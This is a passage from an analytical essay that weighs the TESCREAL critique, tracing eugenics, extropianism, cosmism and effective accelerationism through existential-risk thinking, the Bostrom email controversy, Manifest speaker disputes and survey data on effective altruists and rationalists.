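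The left-wing part of the case causes more problems for Hughes and Sennesh. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane predicted in 1924 that children would one day develop outside the womb, and in 1929 the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined colonies in space and human brains living on in mechanical bodies. Both became communists, so such visions were never exclusive to libertarians. But Haldane was also a eugenicist. According to *Robert Millikan, Japanese Internment, and Eugenics* (2023), he, Huxley and the geneticist Hermann Muller went on arguing for eugenics into the 1960s. A manifesto that Muller helped to write called for "conscious selection" to replace natural selection, with health, intelligence and social behaviour as the most important traits. Haldane's example therefore shows that eugenics had left-wing supporters, but it links transhumanism to eugenics as well as to the left.

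Torres replies that Hughes and Sennesh wrote before Gebru and Torres had published anything on the subject, and relied on a handful of social media posts. That may explain some misreadings, but Hughes and Sennesh kept their objection after the paper came out, and discussed what was wrong with the acronym on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025). Torres has moved somewhat closer to their view of the history. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* grants that a deeper account would go back to "capitalism and Baconianism", and the summary of an encyclopedia entry by Torres, in *TESCREAL*, lists nineteenth-century Russian cosmism alongside eugenics among the movement's roots. The two sides still disagree about how much weight each influence deserves.

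### When origins count as evidence

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief true or false by where it came from. Galton developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression while studying heredity, which he hoped to control. Medical researchers now use both every day. The methods work for reasons that anyone can check, and Galton's purposes don't affect whether a trial's results are sound.

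Critics of the label can commit the fallacy as easily as its supporters. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces Gebru and Torres's complaints about utopian thinking to theological arguments from the early and middle twentieth century against the belief that human progress would bring about God's kingdom. This history may be accurate, but it doesn't show that the complaints are wrong.

However, the descent claim is partly about what people believe, and origins can be legitimate evidence of belief. Europeans long called a meatless diet "Pythagorean", after the Greek philosopher whose followers thought that human souls could pass into animals. Refusing meat would have been a fair sign that someone held this doctrine in ancient Greece, but it is not one today, because people now give up meat for their health, the climate or the animals' sake.

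Holding one of an intellectual tradition's beliefs is a sign that people share the rest of its outlook if two conditions are met. They must hold the belief because earlier members of the tradition taught it, and they must not be ready to accept it on independent grounds, so that they would give it up along with the rest of the outlook. If they have other reasons for the belief, it is little evidence of what else they believe.

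Researchers can check the transmission condition by examining citations. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) did this for a neighbouring field, which asks whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. In one early essay, by Brian Tomasik, six of the seven references were to people associated with transhumanism or effective altruism, two of the TESCREAL movements. But in keyword searches of the wider literature, only 15 works, or 5.6%, matched "transhumanism", and 2.6% matched "effective altruism". Keyword counts miss writers who absorb an idea without using its label, so the true influence was probably larger. Even so, the contrast is a reason not to judge a field by one of its founding texts.

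### Existential risk as lost potential

Bostrom's concept of existential risk is the best single example supporting the descent claim, because it began in an openly transhumanist setting and is now used throughout the field. His 2002 paper appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, formerly the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Writers in that setting were already using the idea of humanity's potential. In *Forecast for the Next Eon*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković asked what cosmology implied for an intelligent community that "wishes to maximize its creative potential". An early version of his paper appeared in the same journal, also in 2002.

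The concept then changed in stages. In 2002, one of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk was the permanent failure to become posthuman. Torres said in the Truthdig conversation that Bostrom widened the concept in 2003 to include explicitly utilitarian considerations. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom described what a stagnant civilisation would fail to reach as "technological maturity" instead of posthumanity. Technological maturity is roughly the point at which a civilisation has nearly all the control over nature that it could ever have. Ord's 2020 definition mentions neither posthumanity nor technological maturity.

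Ord, who worked at Bostrom's institute, clearly inherited the form of Bostrom's concept, including its central idea that a disaster can be final without killing everyone. He inherited less of its transhumanist content. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres has a character modeled on Ord say that fulfilling our potential will require turning humanity into posthumans. In his book, Ord says only that reaching our full potential would probably involve becoming something beyond present-day humans. He still holds the transhumanist hope, but his definition of the concept doesn't include it.

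Whether people would accept the concept on independent grounds depends on which disaster they have in mind. Such grounds are easy to find for extinction. Parfit gave one, and another, which requires no view about future generations, is that everyone now alive would die. Anyone who values freedom has reason to count permanent worldwide tyranny as a comparable catastrophe. But suppose that people live on in peace and comfort for as long as the Earth allows and never become posthuman. It is hard to see why anyone would call that a catastrophe unless they placed great value on posthumanity, or at least on something that only posthumans could achieve.

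A researcher's view of that last case is therefore much better evidence of transhumanism than a citation of Bostrom. Someone who thinks the comfortable future would be a disaster has probably taken more from Bostrom than a definition. But a researcher who worries about engineered viruses and thinks that future would be fine may have taken almost nothing from him except the term "existential risk."

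Torres's best reply is that the argument was always meant to explain what influential people say now, not to infer their beliefs from history. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* starts from their current statements and uses history to explain them. Torres lists founding documents, including Yudkowsky's early essay, Bostrom's "Transhumanist Values" (2003) and works by Kurzweil and Goertzel, and predicts that anyone who reads them will recognise the worldview of Silicon Valley. This is a legitimate way to reason, and linguists do something similar when they infer that French and Italian descend from Latin. The languages share too many detailed resemblances for chance to explain, and written records connect them. When the same detailed picture of digital minds spreading among the stars appears in 1990s extropian writing and in the words of an AI executive who read it, descent is likewise the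 natural explanation.

The reply works only where someone has already established what people now believe, and for many existential-risk researchers nobody has done this. Torres illustrates the worldview with an imaginary party and names 17 real people on whom the guests are based. They include Ord, Beckstead and Bostrom, but most of the others are known for working on AI or funding it. Explaining how DeepMind got its first investors may well require discussing the extropians, but that history would not establish what an epidemiologist who studies extinction risks hopes for.

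Torres also now uses a stricter definition than either of those in the June 2023 article, while noting that Gebru may not share it. Under this definition, a TESCREAList must believe that we ought to create one or more posthuman species, so Torres would exclude some effective altruists. The definition would also exclude a researcher who learned everything from former extropians but wants humanity to stay as it is.

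## Whether eugenic attitudes persist

Gebru and Torres argue that eugenic prejudice survives because of the AGI project's roots, linking those roots to present attitudes with the words "As a result". Movements can lose their founders' prejudices, so the claim needs evidence about people living now. Most of the public evidence concerns race and intelligence.

### What "eugenics" can mean

People use the word "eugenics" for state coercion, for parents' voluntary genetic choices, and for the belief that races differ in inherited intelligence. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others.

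Most people first associate eugenics with state coercion, in which governments decide who may have children, as California did when it sterilised people against their will.

Parents who voluntarily select for genetic traits usually do so during IVF. A clinic creates several embryos and can test each one for single-gene diseases. Some companies also sell polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to estimate, for example, an embryo's risk of heart disease or its likely intelligence. The parents then decide which embryo to implant. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 that they should pick the child who can expect the best life. That child has no complaint, because a different choice would have produced somebody else. Bostrom and Ord added a "reversal test", in which they ask anyone who objects to raising human intelligence whether lowering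 it would be an improvement. Someone who says no to both must think the present level is about ideal, and should explain why.

Disability-rights writers object that selecting against a condition passes judgement on the people who live with it. Other critics doubt that the choice would stay free once most parents were making it, or expect rich families to turn a social advantage into a biological one. Polygenic scores predict only a small part of the variation in intelligence, and they work less well for people without European ancestry. Scholars who share such worries often use the word "eugenics". *Genetic determinism, technology optimism, and race*, for example, lists "a new eugenics" among the risks of genomic science.

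Hicks (2024), in *Weaponizing Value Freedom in Defense of Race Science*, quotes a definition of "racial hereditarianism research" as work claiming that everyday racial categories are biologically meaningful and that genetic differences between races at least partly cause gaps in test scores, education, income and crime. Online, its advocates prefer to call it "human biodiversity", or HBD. Diamond-Hunter (2022), in *Population biology and the implicit scientific backing of the 'Human Biodiversity' movement*, calls HBD one of the more recent versions of purported racial science.

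People who attribute racial gaps in test scores to genes often argue from the fact that intelligence is partly heritable, but heritability within a group implies nothing about the cause of a gap between groups. The geneticist Richard Lewontin imagined sowing seed from one sack in two plots, one with rich soil and one with poor. Plants within each plot would differ in height because of their genes, but the difference between the plots would be due entirely to the soil. The mainstream scientific view is that racial gaps in test scores have environmental causes. Someone can support embryo selection without believing that genes cause these gaps, because selection requires only that genes explain some of the differences between siblings.

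### Bostrom's paper and his email

Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks includes "dysgenic pressures" in the class he called crunches. He wrote that an advanced society might depend on having enough intellectually talented people, and that in some places such people were having fewer children. Over a very long time, he wrote, this might make humanity more fertile and less clever. He did not expect this to matter, because IQ scores had been rising for decades, parents would soon be able to choose genetic enhancements, and natural selection works too slowly to have much effect before other developments overtake it.

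Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* reports that critics have called this concern eugenicist. They have a point, since Huxley had used the same word for the same fear forty years earlier. But Bostrom did not mention race in the passage or propose to stop anyone from having children, and he set the danger aside. The passage is good evidence that he took a eugenic worry seriously enough to list it. It would be stronger evidence about the field if later researchers had studied the danger.

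The email Bostrom sent to the Extropians mailing list in 1996, when he was a student in London, is worse. In a discussion of offensive styles of communication, he gave "Blacks are more stupid than whites" as an example and, as the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell reported, wrote that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He explained that he meant a lower average IQ, without saying what caused the difference, and said that he did not dislike black people or think it fair to treat them badly. He complained that most people would hear the sentence as an expression of hatred, which he spelled out using a racial slur.

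In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom republished the message on 9 January 2023 because he had heard that somebody was searching the archive. He called it disgusting and said that he had apologised within a day of sending it and that it did not represent his views "then or now". The claim about his views "then" is hard to reconcile with the message itself, in which he wrote that he thought the sentence was true. He blamed unequal access to education, nutrition and healthcare for some disparities in cognitive ability, and left experts to debate whether genes also played a role. He said he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but he favoured wide parental choice, including some uses that count as enhancement.

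The passage on genes caused nearly as much anger as the email. The person who shared the apology on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *[Linkpost] Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, thought it sounded like a dog-whistle and suspected that Bostrom might still hold the old view to some degree. Bostrom's wording fits both that suspicion and real indifference to the question, which is what he professed.

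Oxford opened an investigation and, according to EdCentral, condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible". Bostrom later posted an extract from the outcome, dated 10 August 2023, in which the university told him "we do not consider you to be a racist" and accepted his apology as sincere. Bostrom's *CV* shows his Oxford posts ending in 2024, the year the Future of Humanity Institute closed. The university had already frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, well before the email surfaced.

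On 12 January, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences and its forum, condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words". It said that a core belief of effective altruism is that "all people count equally". The most popular reply came from Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong. He denied that this was a core belief. He thought that people are in practice worth about the same because their minds do not differ very much, but he could not rule out that a future finding would change this conclusion. Others replied that he had misread the principle, which they took from Bentham and Singer to mean that equal interests count equally, whoever has them.

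Habryka did not endorse any claim about race, but his argument is relevant because it makes equal worth depend on a fact about minds, and the old eugenicists ranked people by their minds. Other effective altruists who replied found this as objectionable as an outsider might. In *Do better, please*, another thread about the email, a long-standing utilitarian wrote that the forum's reaction had shaken their faith in effective altruism more than the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. Another commenter there dismissed "race science" as a buzzword that activist academics had invented.

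Forum threads are a poor guide to how many people hold each view, partly because some people who find the subject hard to debate stay away, while those who enjoy debating it have no such reason to. Habiba Banu wrote in *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* (2023) that she found debating race and IQ exceptionally tough and would stay out of the comments.

The harshest institutional response came from two existential-risk researchers, Seth Baum and Tony Barrett of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank. On 19 January they condemned both Bostrom's email and his apology. They argued (GCRI, 2023) that by leaving the genetic question open, Bostrom had aligned himself with systemic racism, intentionally or not. They wanted the leadership of his institute to undergo training, and they acknowledged that the wider field "struggles with issues of race".

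### The speakers at Manifest

Manifest is an annual conference on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The betting site Manifold started it, and it takes place at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley that Habryka's organisation runs. The dispute over its guests reached the national press in June 2024, but it had begun the year before. David Thorstad, a philosopher and persistent critic of effective altruism, lists the speakers he considers objectionable:

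| Year | Speakers and guests on Thorstad's list |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Jonathan Anomaly spoke; after protests, the organisers changed Richard Hanania's talk to a book signing |
| 2024 | Hanania and Anomaly returned as special guests; Brian Chau, Razib Khan and Stephen Hsu spoke |
| 2025 | Hanania, Hsu and the pseudonymous blogger Cremieux |
| 2026 | Khan, Hsu and Cremieux |

These guests are controversial for different reasons. Anomaly wrote a 2018 article called "Defending Eugenics", and Hsu co-founded a company that screens embryos. HuffPost revealed in August 2023 that Hanania, a political writer, had once written under a pseudonym for white-supremacist websites and called for the forced sterilisation of people with low IQs. He has disowned those articles. An organiser later described the controversy as if it were about modifying and screening embryos. A critic replied that the speakers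 were controversial because they routinely endorsed human biodiversity, not because of their opinions on embryo selection.

In *Why so many racists at Manifest*, a forum thread about the 2024 event, an organiser defended the conference by publishing a long guest list. It includes several people who work on existential risk from AI, such as Katja Grace, Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, as well as the journalist Kelsey Piper and the philosopher Agnes Callard. Most people on the list have no connection with race science, and nobody can infer Carlsmith's opinions from Hanania's presence. The organisers' decision to invite the same two men back as special guests, despite knowing about the objections in 2023, is more revealing. They evidently considered such views acceptable in a speaker, whether or not they shared them.

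Defenders of the invitations argued that a community that polices guest lists will find it harder to discover what is true. *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024*, written by an attendee, describes the crowd as friendly and clever, but reports that the disputed speakers had attracted a significant number of people interested mainly in controversial topics, above all eugenics. The attendee also saw fairly few effective altruists and called the events "very rationalist-coded". On this account, Manifest is evidence about part of the rationalist scene, but only weak evidence about effective altruists or existential-risk researchers.

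### Thorstad on "human biodiversity"

Thorstad began a series of blog posts on human biodiversity in the same month as the 2024 conference. *Human biodiversity (Part 4)* deals with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex, now succeeded by Astral Codex Ten, is among the most widely read in the rationalist community. Thorstad relies on a leaked private email, Alexander's published posts and Alexander's friendly treatment of writers who promote human biodiversity.

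Some rationalists rejected the case entirely. In a LessWrong discussion of the post, one reader complained that Thorstad quoted out of context, interpreted everything in the worst way and listed every racist Alexander had ever said anything kind about. The complaint is partly fair. For example, Thorstad took seriously Alexander's suggestion that Charles Murray, who writes about race and IQ, should run welfare policy, but Alexander made it in a list of cabinet picks written at least half in jest.

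The case that eugenic attitudes persist rests on more than jokes. According to a former admirer posting on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alexander, one of the movement's most influential writers, said in a review of a book by Hanania that he put "moderate probability" on some HBD views being true.

Another of Thorstad's examples is Alexander's past support for Project Prevention, an American charity that pays people addicted to drugs to accept sterilisation or long-term contraception. Forum readers objected to Thorstad's description of it as a slide into eugenics. They noted that the charity's founder had adopted children of an addicted mother, and that 61.3% of the 7,833 people it had paid by May 2022 were white and 20.8% black. No government forces anybody to take the money, but someone who needs cash for drugs and agrees to permanent sterilisation is choosing less freely than a couple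 at an IVF clinic.

Some of the strongest condemnations of "human biodiversity" (HBD) come from people who once believed in it. A commenter on *Does it matter that some EAs think Black people are stupider*, who had spent more than a decade among rationalists, discovered HBD through Slate Star Codex and endorsed it in 2015 and 2016. They called promoting it one of the biggest regrets of their life and described seemingly kind friends who moved to the far right after adopting it. This is one person's experience, but it shows how a reader could come to such beliefs through a rationalist blog.

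### From cases to numbers

The 2020 Slate Star Codex survey, quoted in Sempere (2023), asked Alexander's readers for their opinion of human biodiversity, "eg the belief that races differ genetically in socially relevant ways", on a scale from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). Of all respondents, 20.8% chose 4 and 8.7% chose 5. Nearly three in ten were therefore favourable, too large a share to attribute to a few trolls.

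Forum users disagreed about what those answers meant. One said he could accept the quoted belief because sickle-cell disease is more common among people of African descent, which matters when hospitals plan their services. Another called this disingenuous and said everyone knew what the question really meant. Most readers who recognised the phrase "human biodiversity" probably did know, but the wording makes it impossible to distinguish their answers from those of people who didn't.

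The figure also describes the readers of one blog. Only 993 of the several thousand respondents said outright that they were effective altruists, so the overall result mostly reflects the views of other readers. Existential-risk researchers are a far smaller group still. Later surveys of the same readership have the same limitation. For example, the 5,975 respondents in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) also chose to take a blog's survey.

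To find out whether eugenic attitudes are common among existential-risk researchers, someone would have to survey people from a list of them, such as those who have published papers on global catastrophes and the staff of the relevant institutes. The survey should ask separately about compulsory limits on having children, about embryo selection, and about whether genes explain part of the gap in average test scores between races. It should also include comparable academics in other fields, because a belief that is equally common among economists or physicists cannot be one that existential-risk researchers in particular got from the extropians.

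Some people would lie, even anonymously. Pollsters sometimes use a list experiment to reduce this problem. Half the sample sees four harmless statements, and each person reports only how many they agree with. The other half sees the same four plus the one about race. If the averages are 2.00 and 2.15, about 15% of people agree with the extra statement, though no individual has had to admit it. But with 200 people in each half, the margin of error would be roughly 20 percentage points, so the true share could be anything from zero to about a third. In a field of a few hundred people, a direct question with strong guarantees of anonymity would probably give a better estimate.

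## Extropianism and cosmism today

Probably very few existential-risk researchers would call themselves extropians or cosmists if surveyed. The E and the C could still belong in the acronym if the two movements passed on beliefs that researchers hold now. The movements' organisations left a fairly clear record, and readers can check Bostrom's best-known paper on settling space to see which of their ideas reached longtermism.

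### The Extropy Institute

Tom Bell coined the word "extropy" in 1988 as an opposite to entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. It was the title of a magazine, *Extropy*, that he started with Max More. They founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, and over the next 16 years it held five conferences and ran several email lists.

More wrote the movement's principles and kept revising them. The 2003 version has seven: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking. According to Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, the principles were not meant to specify particular beliefs, technologies or policies. They are therefore a poor test of who is an extropian, since many people who have never heard of More believe in self-improvement and rational thinking.

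The politics were more distinctive, though they softened. An earlier version of *The Extropian Principles* included "Spontaneous Order", which meant decentralised, voluntary coordination of the kind free-market economists admire. In October 1998, More told the mailing list in *Extropian Principles 3.0* that he had replaced it with "Open Society", which still opposed authoritarian control but also endorsed the rule of law. Outsiders still saw the group as libertarian. When it closed, a History News Network blogger called it one of the most intriguing libertarian organisations (*Extropy Institute closing doors*, 2006).

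The mailing list probably had more influence than the institute. Besides Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Goertzel, the list's members included Anders Sandberg, who later worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Hal Finney, who received the first bitcoin payment.

On 3 May 2006 the Extropy Institute's president, Vita-More (2006), announced in *Extropy Institute's Future* that the institute was closing. The letter, which also appears on the institute's *Support our future*, reports that the board voted unanimously and considered the mission "essentially completed". The longevity blog Fight Aging! agreed in *Chapter's End* that the institute had met its original goals, but thought that its chapter had ended a few years before.

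The board wanted its "Proactionary Principle" to be the institute's legacy. It opposed the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should restrict a technology that might do serious harm even before anyone has proved the danger. Under More's alternative, governments would count the benefits a restriction would prevent as well as the harms it would avoid. Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes* summarized the principle as moving forward and letting human creativity solve new problems as they arise.

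### Two kinds of cosmism

Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian and Orthodox Christian, believed that the living had a duty to resurrect the dead, which he called the "Common Task". It would involve gathering the dust of our ancestors, some of it from space, and the resurrected would need other planets to live on. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who had read in Fedorov's library as a teenager, worked out the basic equation of rocket flight and published it in 1903. Fedorov wanted to settle space mainly out of duty to past generations, whereas longtermists who want to settle it are usually thinking of future ones.

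Modern cosmism took its name from the Russians about a century later. In June 2008 a group of transhumanists launched the Order of Cosmic Engineers at a meeting inside the online game World of Warcraft. The founders included Goertzel, More, Vita-More, the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge, the biotechnology entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt and Giulio Prisco, an Italian physicist who had worked at the European Space Agency. They described the Order as an "unreligion" that would offer the fellowship of a religion without requiring faith. Van Nedervelde (2008) presented its prospectus, which set out a sequence of goals from recruiting a community, through mind uploading, to creating new universes.

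Goertzel's book *A Cosmist Manifesto* grew out of this group. In it, he explains that Prisco had posted a "mini-manifesto" to the Order's mailing list, which Goertzel edited into the Ten Cosmist Convictions. Goertzel also added ideas of his own. The first principle in *Some Cosmist Principles* (Goertzel 2010) is panpsychism, the view that everything that exists has some form of awareness.

Hardly anyone joined the Order of Cosmic Engineers. In *On the Yes! statement by the Order of Cosmic Engineers*, the philosopher Russell Blackford called its leadership a who's who of transhumanism. He knew several of the leaders and regarded some as friends, yet he wrote that he had barely heard of the Order. Prisco (2014) recalled in *Virtually Sacred, by Robert Geraci* that the project stalled because the founders could not agree on its core ideas. He described the wider movement as "still very small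 despite our efforts".

Prisco's next venture, the Turing Church, effectively took over from the Order in 2010. Its first online workshop had five speakers and its second had thirteen. The church's Facebook group had 860 members in August 2019, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Turing Church Timeline*. Joining a Facebook group takes little effort, so the number of active cosmists was presumably far smaller.

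### The cost of a second's delay

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an idea that any extropian would have welcomed. It argues that stars are burning now with nobody there to use their energy, so every delay in settling space means that some people who could have lived never will.

Bostrom estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumes that it has 10^13 stars and that advanced technology could extract 10^42 computing operations per second from each, for a total of 10^55. Simulating a human brain might take 10^17 operations per second, and including its surroundings might not add much. The computers could therefore simulate about 10^38 people at once. If each simulated life lasts a century, a century's delay means the loss of 10^38 lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10^28 lives per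 second, which Bostrom rounds to 10^29.

Every number in this calculation is a guess, and the result depends on simulated people being conscious. Bostrom therefore gives a second estimate that excludes them. If ten billion biological humans could live around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would mean more than 10^13 (ten trillion) fewer lives.

Bostrom concludes from these figures that a total utilitarian should accept almost any delay in developing technology that makes the eventual outcome safer, even though the figures seem to favour developing it as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything we do now could bring space settlement forward by only years or decades. If a civilisation in space would last a billion years, raising the chance that it ever exists by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, or ten million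 years of delay.

On a person-affecting view, the answer depends on whether anyone now alive will benefit from settling space. If nobody will, extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each living person, a loss Bostrom puts in the same range as world poverty and disease. But he thinks it would be overconfident to give less than a 1% chance to breakthroughs, such as a cure for ageing, that would let some living people enjoy the benefits. That chance makes speed matter a great deal, because people die of old age while they wait. So the case for hurrying in Bostrom's paper is strongest for people who care about those now alive and hope that some of them will live for a very long time.

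### The ten convictions against Bostrom's paper

The Convictions circulated among transhumanists of many kinds. For instance, Cannon (2010) went through them one by one from a Mormon point of view in *Brief Comparison of Cosmism and Transfigurism*. Comparing the Convictions with "Astronomical Waste", a founding text of longtermism, shows how much of the cosmist programme that text contains.

| Cosmist conviction | "Astronomical Waste" |
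|---|---|
| 1. Humans will merge with technology | Mentions greatly expanded mental capacities as a possible benefit for people now alive |
| 2. We will develop sentient AI and upload minds | The larger estimate consists of simulated people, but Bostrom does not discuss uploading the living |
| 3. We will spread to the stars and merge with other species | Settlement is central; aliens appear only in a footnote, as possible earlier settlers |
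| 4. Virtual worlds will support conscious beings | Yes, since the computers simulate people's surroundings too |
| 5. We will engineer space and time | Absent |
| 6. We will resurrect the dead | Absent; our effect on the well-being of past people is "relatively small or even zero" |
| 7. Intelligent life will steer the evolution of the cosmos | Absent as a goal; stars matter as resources for people |
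| 8. All minds that want abundance will have it | Assumes only that future lives would be worth living |
| 9. New ethical systems will emerge | Absent; Bostrom applies existing moral theories |
| 10. Awareness will become far deeper and richer | Possible, but the argument does not need it |

Space settlement and digital minds are the main points in common. Resurrection, the central purpose of Fedorov's cosmism, has disappeared, along with everything mystical. IEET's *Minimalist, Open, Extensible Cosmism* (2015) shows that Prisco still held on to resurrection. At a cosmist meeting in New York that year, he described advanced civilisations that might resurrect the dead and called this vision "essentially equivalent to religion".

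The two texts also have different purposes. The Convictions are predictions about what we will do, and none of them allows for the possibility that humanity dies out first, which is Bostrom's main subject. Later writers have moved even further from his opening point about delay. According to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Astronomical waste*, longtermists who use the phrase typically mean the loss from never settling space, or from settling it badly, rather than from delay.

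Longtermism's argument does not require either of the points that survive from cosmism, expansion into space and digital minds. The number of future people could be very large without them. In his 2013 paper on existential risk, Bostrom calculated that a billion people living on Earth at any one time for a billion years would amount to 10^16 lives of a century each, compared with his estimate of 10^58 for digital people. Greaves and MacAskill used 10^24 as their main estimate of the number of future people, but also tried 10^14, roughly the number who would live if Earth's population stayed at ten billion for another million years.

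### Whether the ideas outlived the movements

On a podcast in December 2024, Oliver Habryka of LessWrong made fun of Gebru and Torres's acronym, saying, "I've never in my life met a cosmist; apparently I'm great friends with them." He hosts conferences for rationalists and effective altruists, so he would probably know if many of them were cosmists. His remark is good evidence that cosmism is not an active movement in those circles, although Goertzel, a cosmist, once worked for Yudkowsky's institute.

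However, a movement's ideas can outlast it. Few people today call themselves Benthamites, but governments weigh costs and benefits in a way Bentham would recognise. Torres's comparison with suburban sprawl allows for this, since a suburb's houses can remain after its name falls out of use. Even Brennan agrees that some of the ideas are widespread. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen regards delay as deadly, yet both assume that intelligent beings descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars.

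This defence works well for extropianism. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" cites Eric Drexler, Hans Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge, all of whom the extropians read eagerly, and he thanks Hanson for comments. The paper's picture of the future plainly owes a good deal to that milieu, even if its moral theory came from elsewhere.

The defence fails for modern cosmism because Bostrom published his paper five years before the Order of Cosmic Engineers existed and seven years before Goertzel's manifesto. Any influence could only have run from him to them. The older Russian tradition came early enough, but he cites none of its writers, and there is little sign that the American transhumanists of the 1990s got their ideas from it. Tsiolkovsky may have had an indirect influence through the history of rocketry, but that would apply to anyone who has thought about space travel, including people at NASA who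 have no interest in posthumans.

Prisco himself considers cosmists and extropians very similar, and longtermism lacks much of what distinguishes cosmism. The C in TESCREAL therefore extends the acronym to Goertzel, which matters for the history of AGI, but it adds almost nothing to an account of what existential-risk researchers believe.

Extropian politics did not carry over into existential-risk research either. Yudkowsky's proposed pause would require governments to stop companies from building what they want. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom considered whether preventing some catastrophes might require much stronger global governance and surveillance. A believer in spontaneous order could hardly accept either idea. Even among transhumanists, libertarians no longer dominated by 2009, when IEET's *Cosmic Engineers Defend Transhumanism’s Radicalism* described most of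 the movement as left of centre.

### Effective accelerationism

The closest thing to a revival of extropianism began on Twitter in 2022, when two pseudonymous users, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, started "effective accelerationism" (e/acc), a pun on effective altruism. Beff Jezos turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a quantum-computing researcher who had founded the hardware company Extropic. The movement's supporters want people to develop AI as fast as possible, through AGI to superintelligence.

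In an interview in Prisco and Kazlev (2024), *Terasem Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*, Prisco calls e/acc "a version of extropianism adapted to this decade", pointing to its ultra-libertarian politics and its optimism about technology. He also names two predecessors that the TESCREAL acronym leaves out. One is the philosopher Nick Land, who describes capitalism as a kind of intelligence that drives history without caring what happens to people. The other is Italian futurism. Andreessen quotes its founder, Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023).

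The movement's founders also appeal to the physicist Jeremy England's theory that living things are pockets of order that help the universe become disordered faster. On this view, intelligent machines and growing economies would use up energy faster still, so building them would serve what Prisco calls the will of the universe. But the fact that something tends to happen is not a reason to help it happen, just as the body's tendency to decay is not an argument against medicine. Prisco is sympathetic to the movement but objects for a different reason. He says that human wishes are part of the universe too, and he would like an e/acc "with a human face".

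His complaint concerns the main difference from the older movement. More's principles were about removing limits on people so that they could live longer and become wiser. Verdon and Bayeslord declared no particular allegiance to biological life, and said this distinguished their view from transhumanism. They revived the extropians' haste and distrust of government, but cared less whether the people who built the future would live to enjoy it.

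Supporters of e/acc mostly dismiss the risk from AI, which existential-risk researchers worry about most, though someone could support e/acc and still study pandemics or asteroids. Prisco says in the interview that he does not take fear of AI seriously, and that trying to stop its development would be dangerous because it would leave the technology to China and to terrorists. Two years later, the religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci argued in a book that fear of extinction had brought ideas such as mind uploading into the mainstream. Reviewing the book in *Terasem Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*, Prisco (2026) replied that hope had drawn him and many others to these ideas, and wrote, "I don't spend any time worrying about existential risks." Andreessen goes further in his manifesto, which lists "existential risk" among the names of a long campaign against technology and life.

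## What surveys show about effective altruists, rationalists and AI safety researchers

Nobody appears to have asked a broad sample of existential-risk researchers what they think of all seven ideologies. The closest evidence comes from surveys of effective altruists, readers of rationalist websites, and people who work on AI. These surveys show how common longtermism is among effective altruists, whether respondents share the extropians' politics, and whether people who worry about a particular risk also hold distinctive beliefs about the far future.

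### The surveys and who answered them

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism, runs the EA Survey of the movement's members. In November and December 2022, about 3,000 people rated how much priority effective altruists should give to various causes. Elsey and Moss report these ratings in *EA Survey*, along with the results of a supplement that about 600 people answered between December 2023 and January 2024. Of the 2,078 respondents to the 2024 survey, about 1,850 rated causes. Pedersen and Moss analyse their answers in *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization*.

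LessWrong's users run an unofficial census. According to the site's *Surveys* index, one launched on 2 December 2023. Over 32 days, 558 people took it, about three-quarters of them through a link on the site. The 2025 survey of Astral Codex Ten readers was more than ten times as large.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers two more surveys, from the spring of 2024. The company, which does alignment research itself, advertised them on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. About 125 respondents were alignment researchers with current grants. About 250 were effective altruists who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause and did not do technical alignment work.

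*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of AI experts in general, which provides a comparison. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and got 111 responses.

| Survey | Respondents | Politics | Ethics and the future | Priorities and risks |
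|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Survey 2022 | About 3,000 | – | 46% agree that the very long-term future matters most, 37% disagree | 38% give their highest rating only to causes classed as longtermist, 21% only to causes classed as neartermist |
| EA Survey 2024 | 2,078 | 70% left or centre-left, 11.9% centre, 7.3% libertarian, 4.5% right or centre-right | Neutral on longtermism on average, but with two opposed camps | 35% call AI risk the top priority, 30% global health and poverty |
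| LessWrong census 2023 | 558 | 32.3% liberal, 25.2% libertarian, 22.3% social democrat, 2.0% conservative | 63.9% lean towards consequentialism | – |
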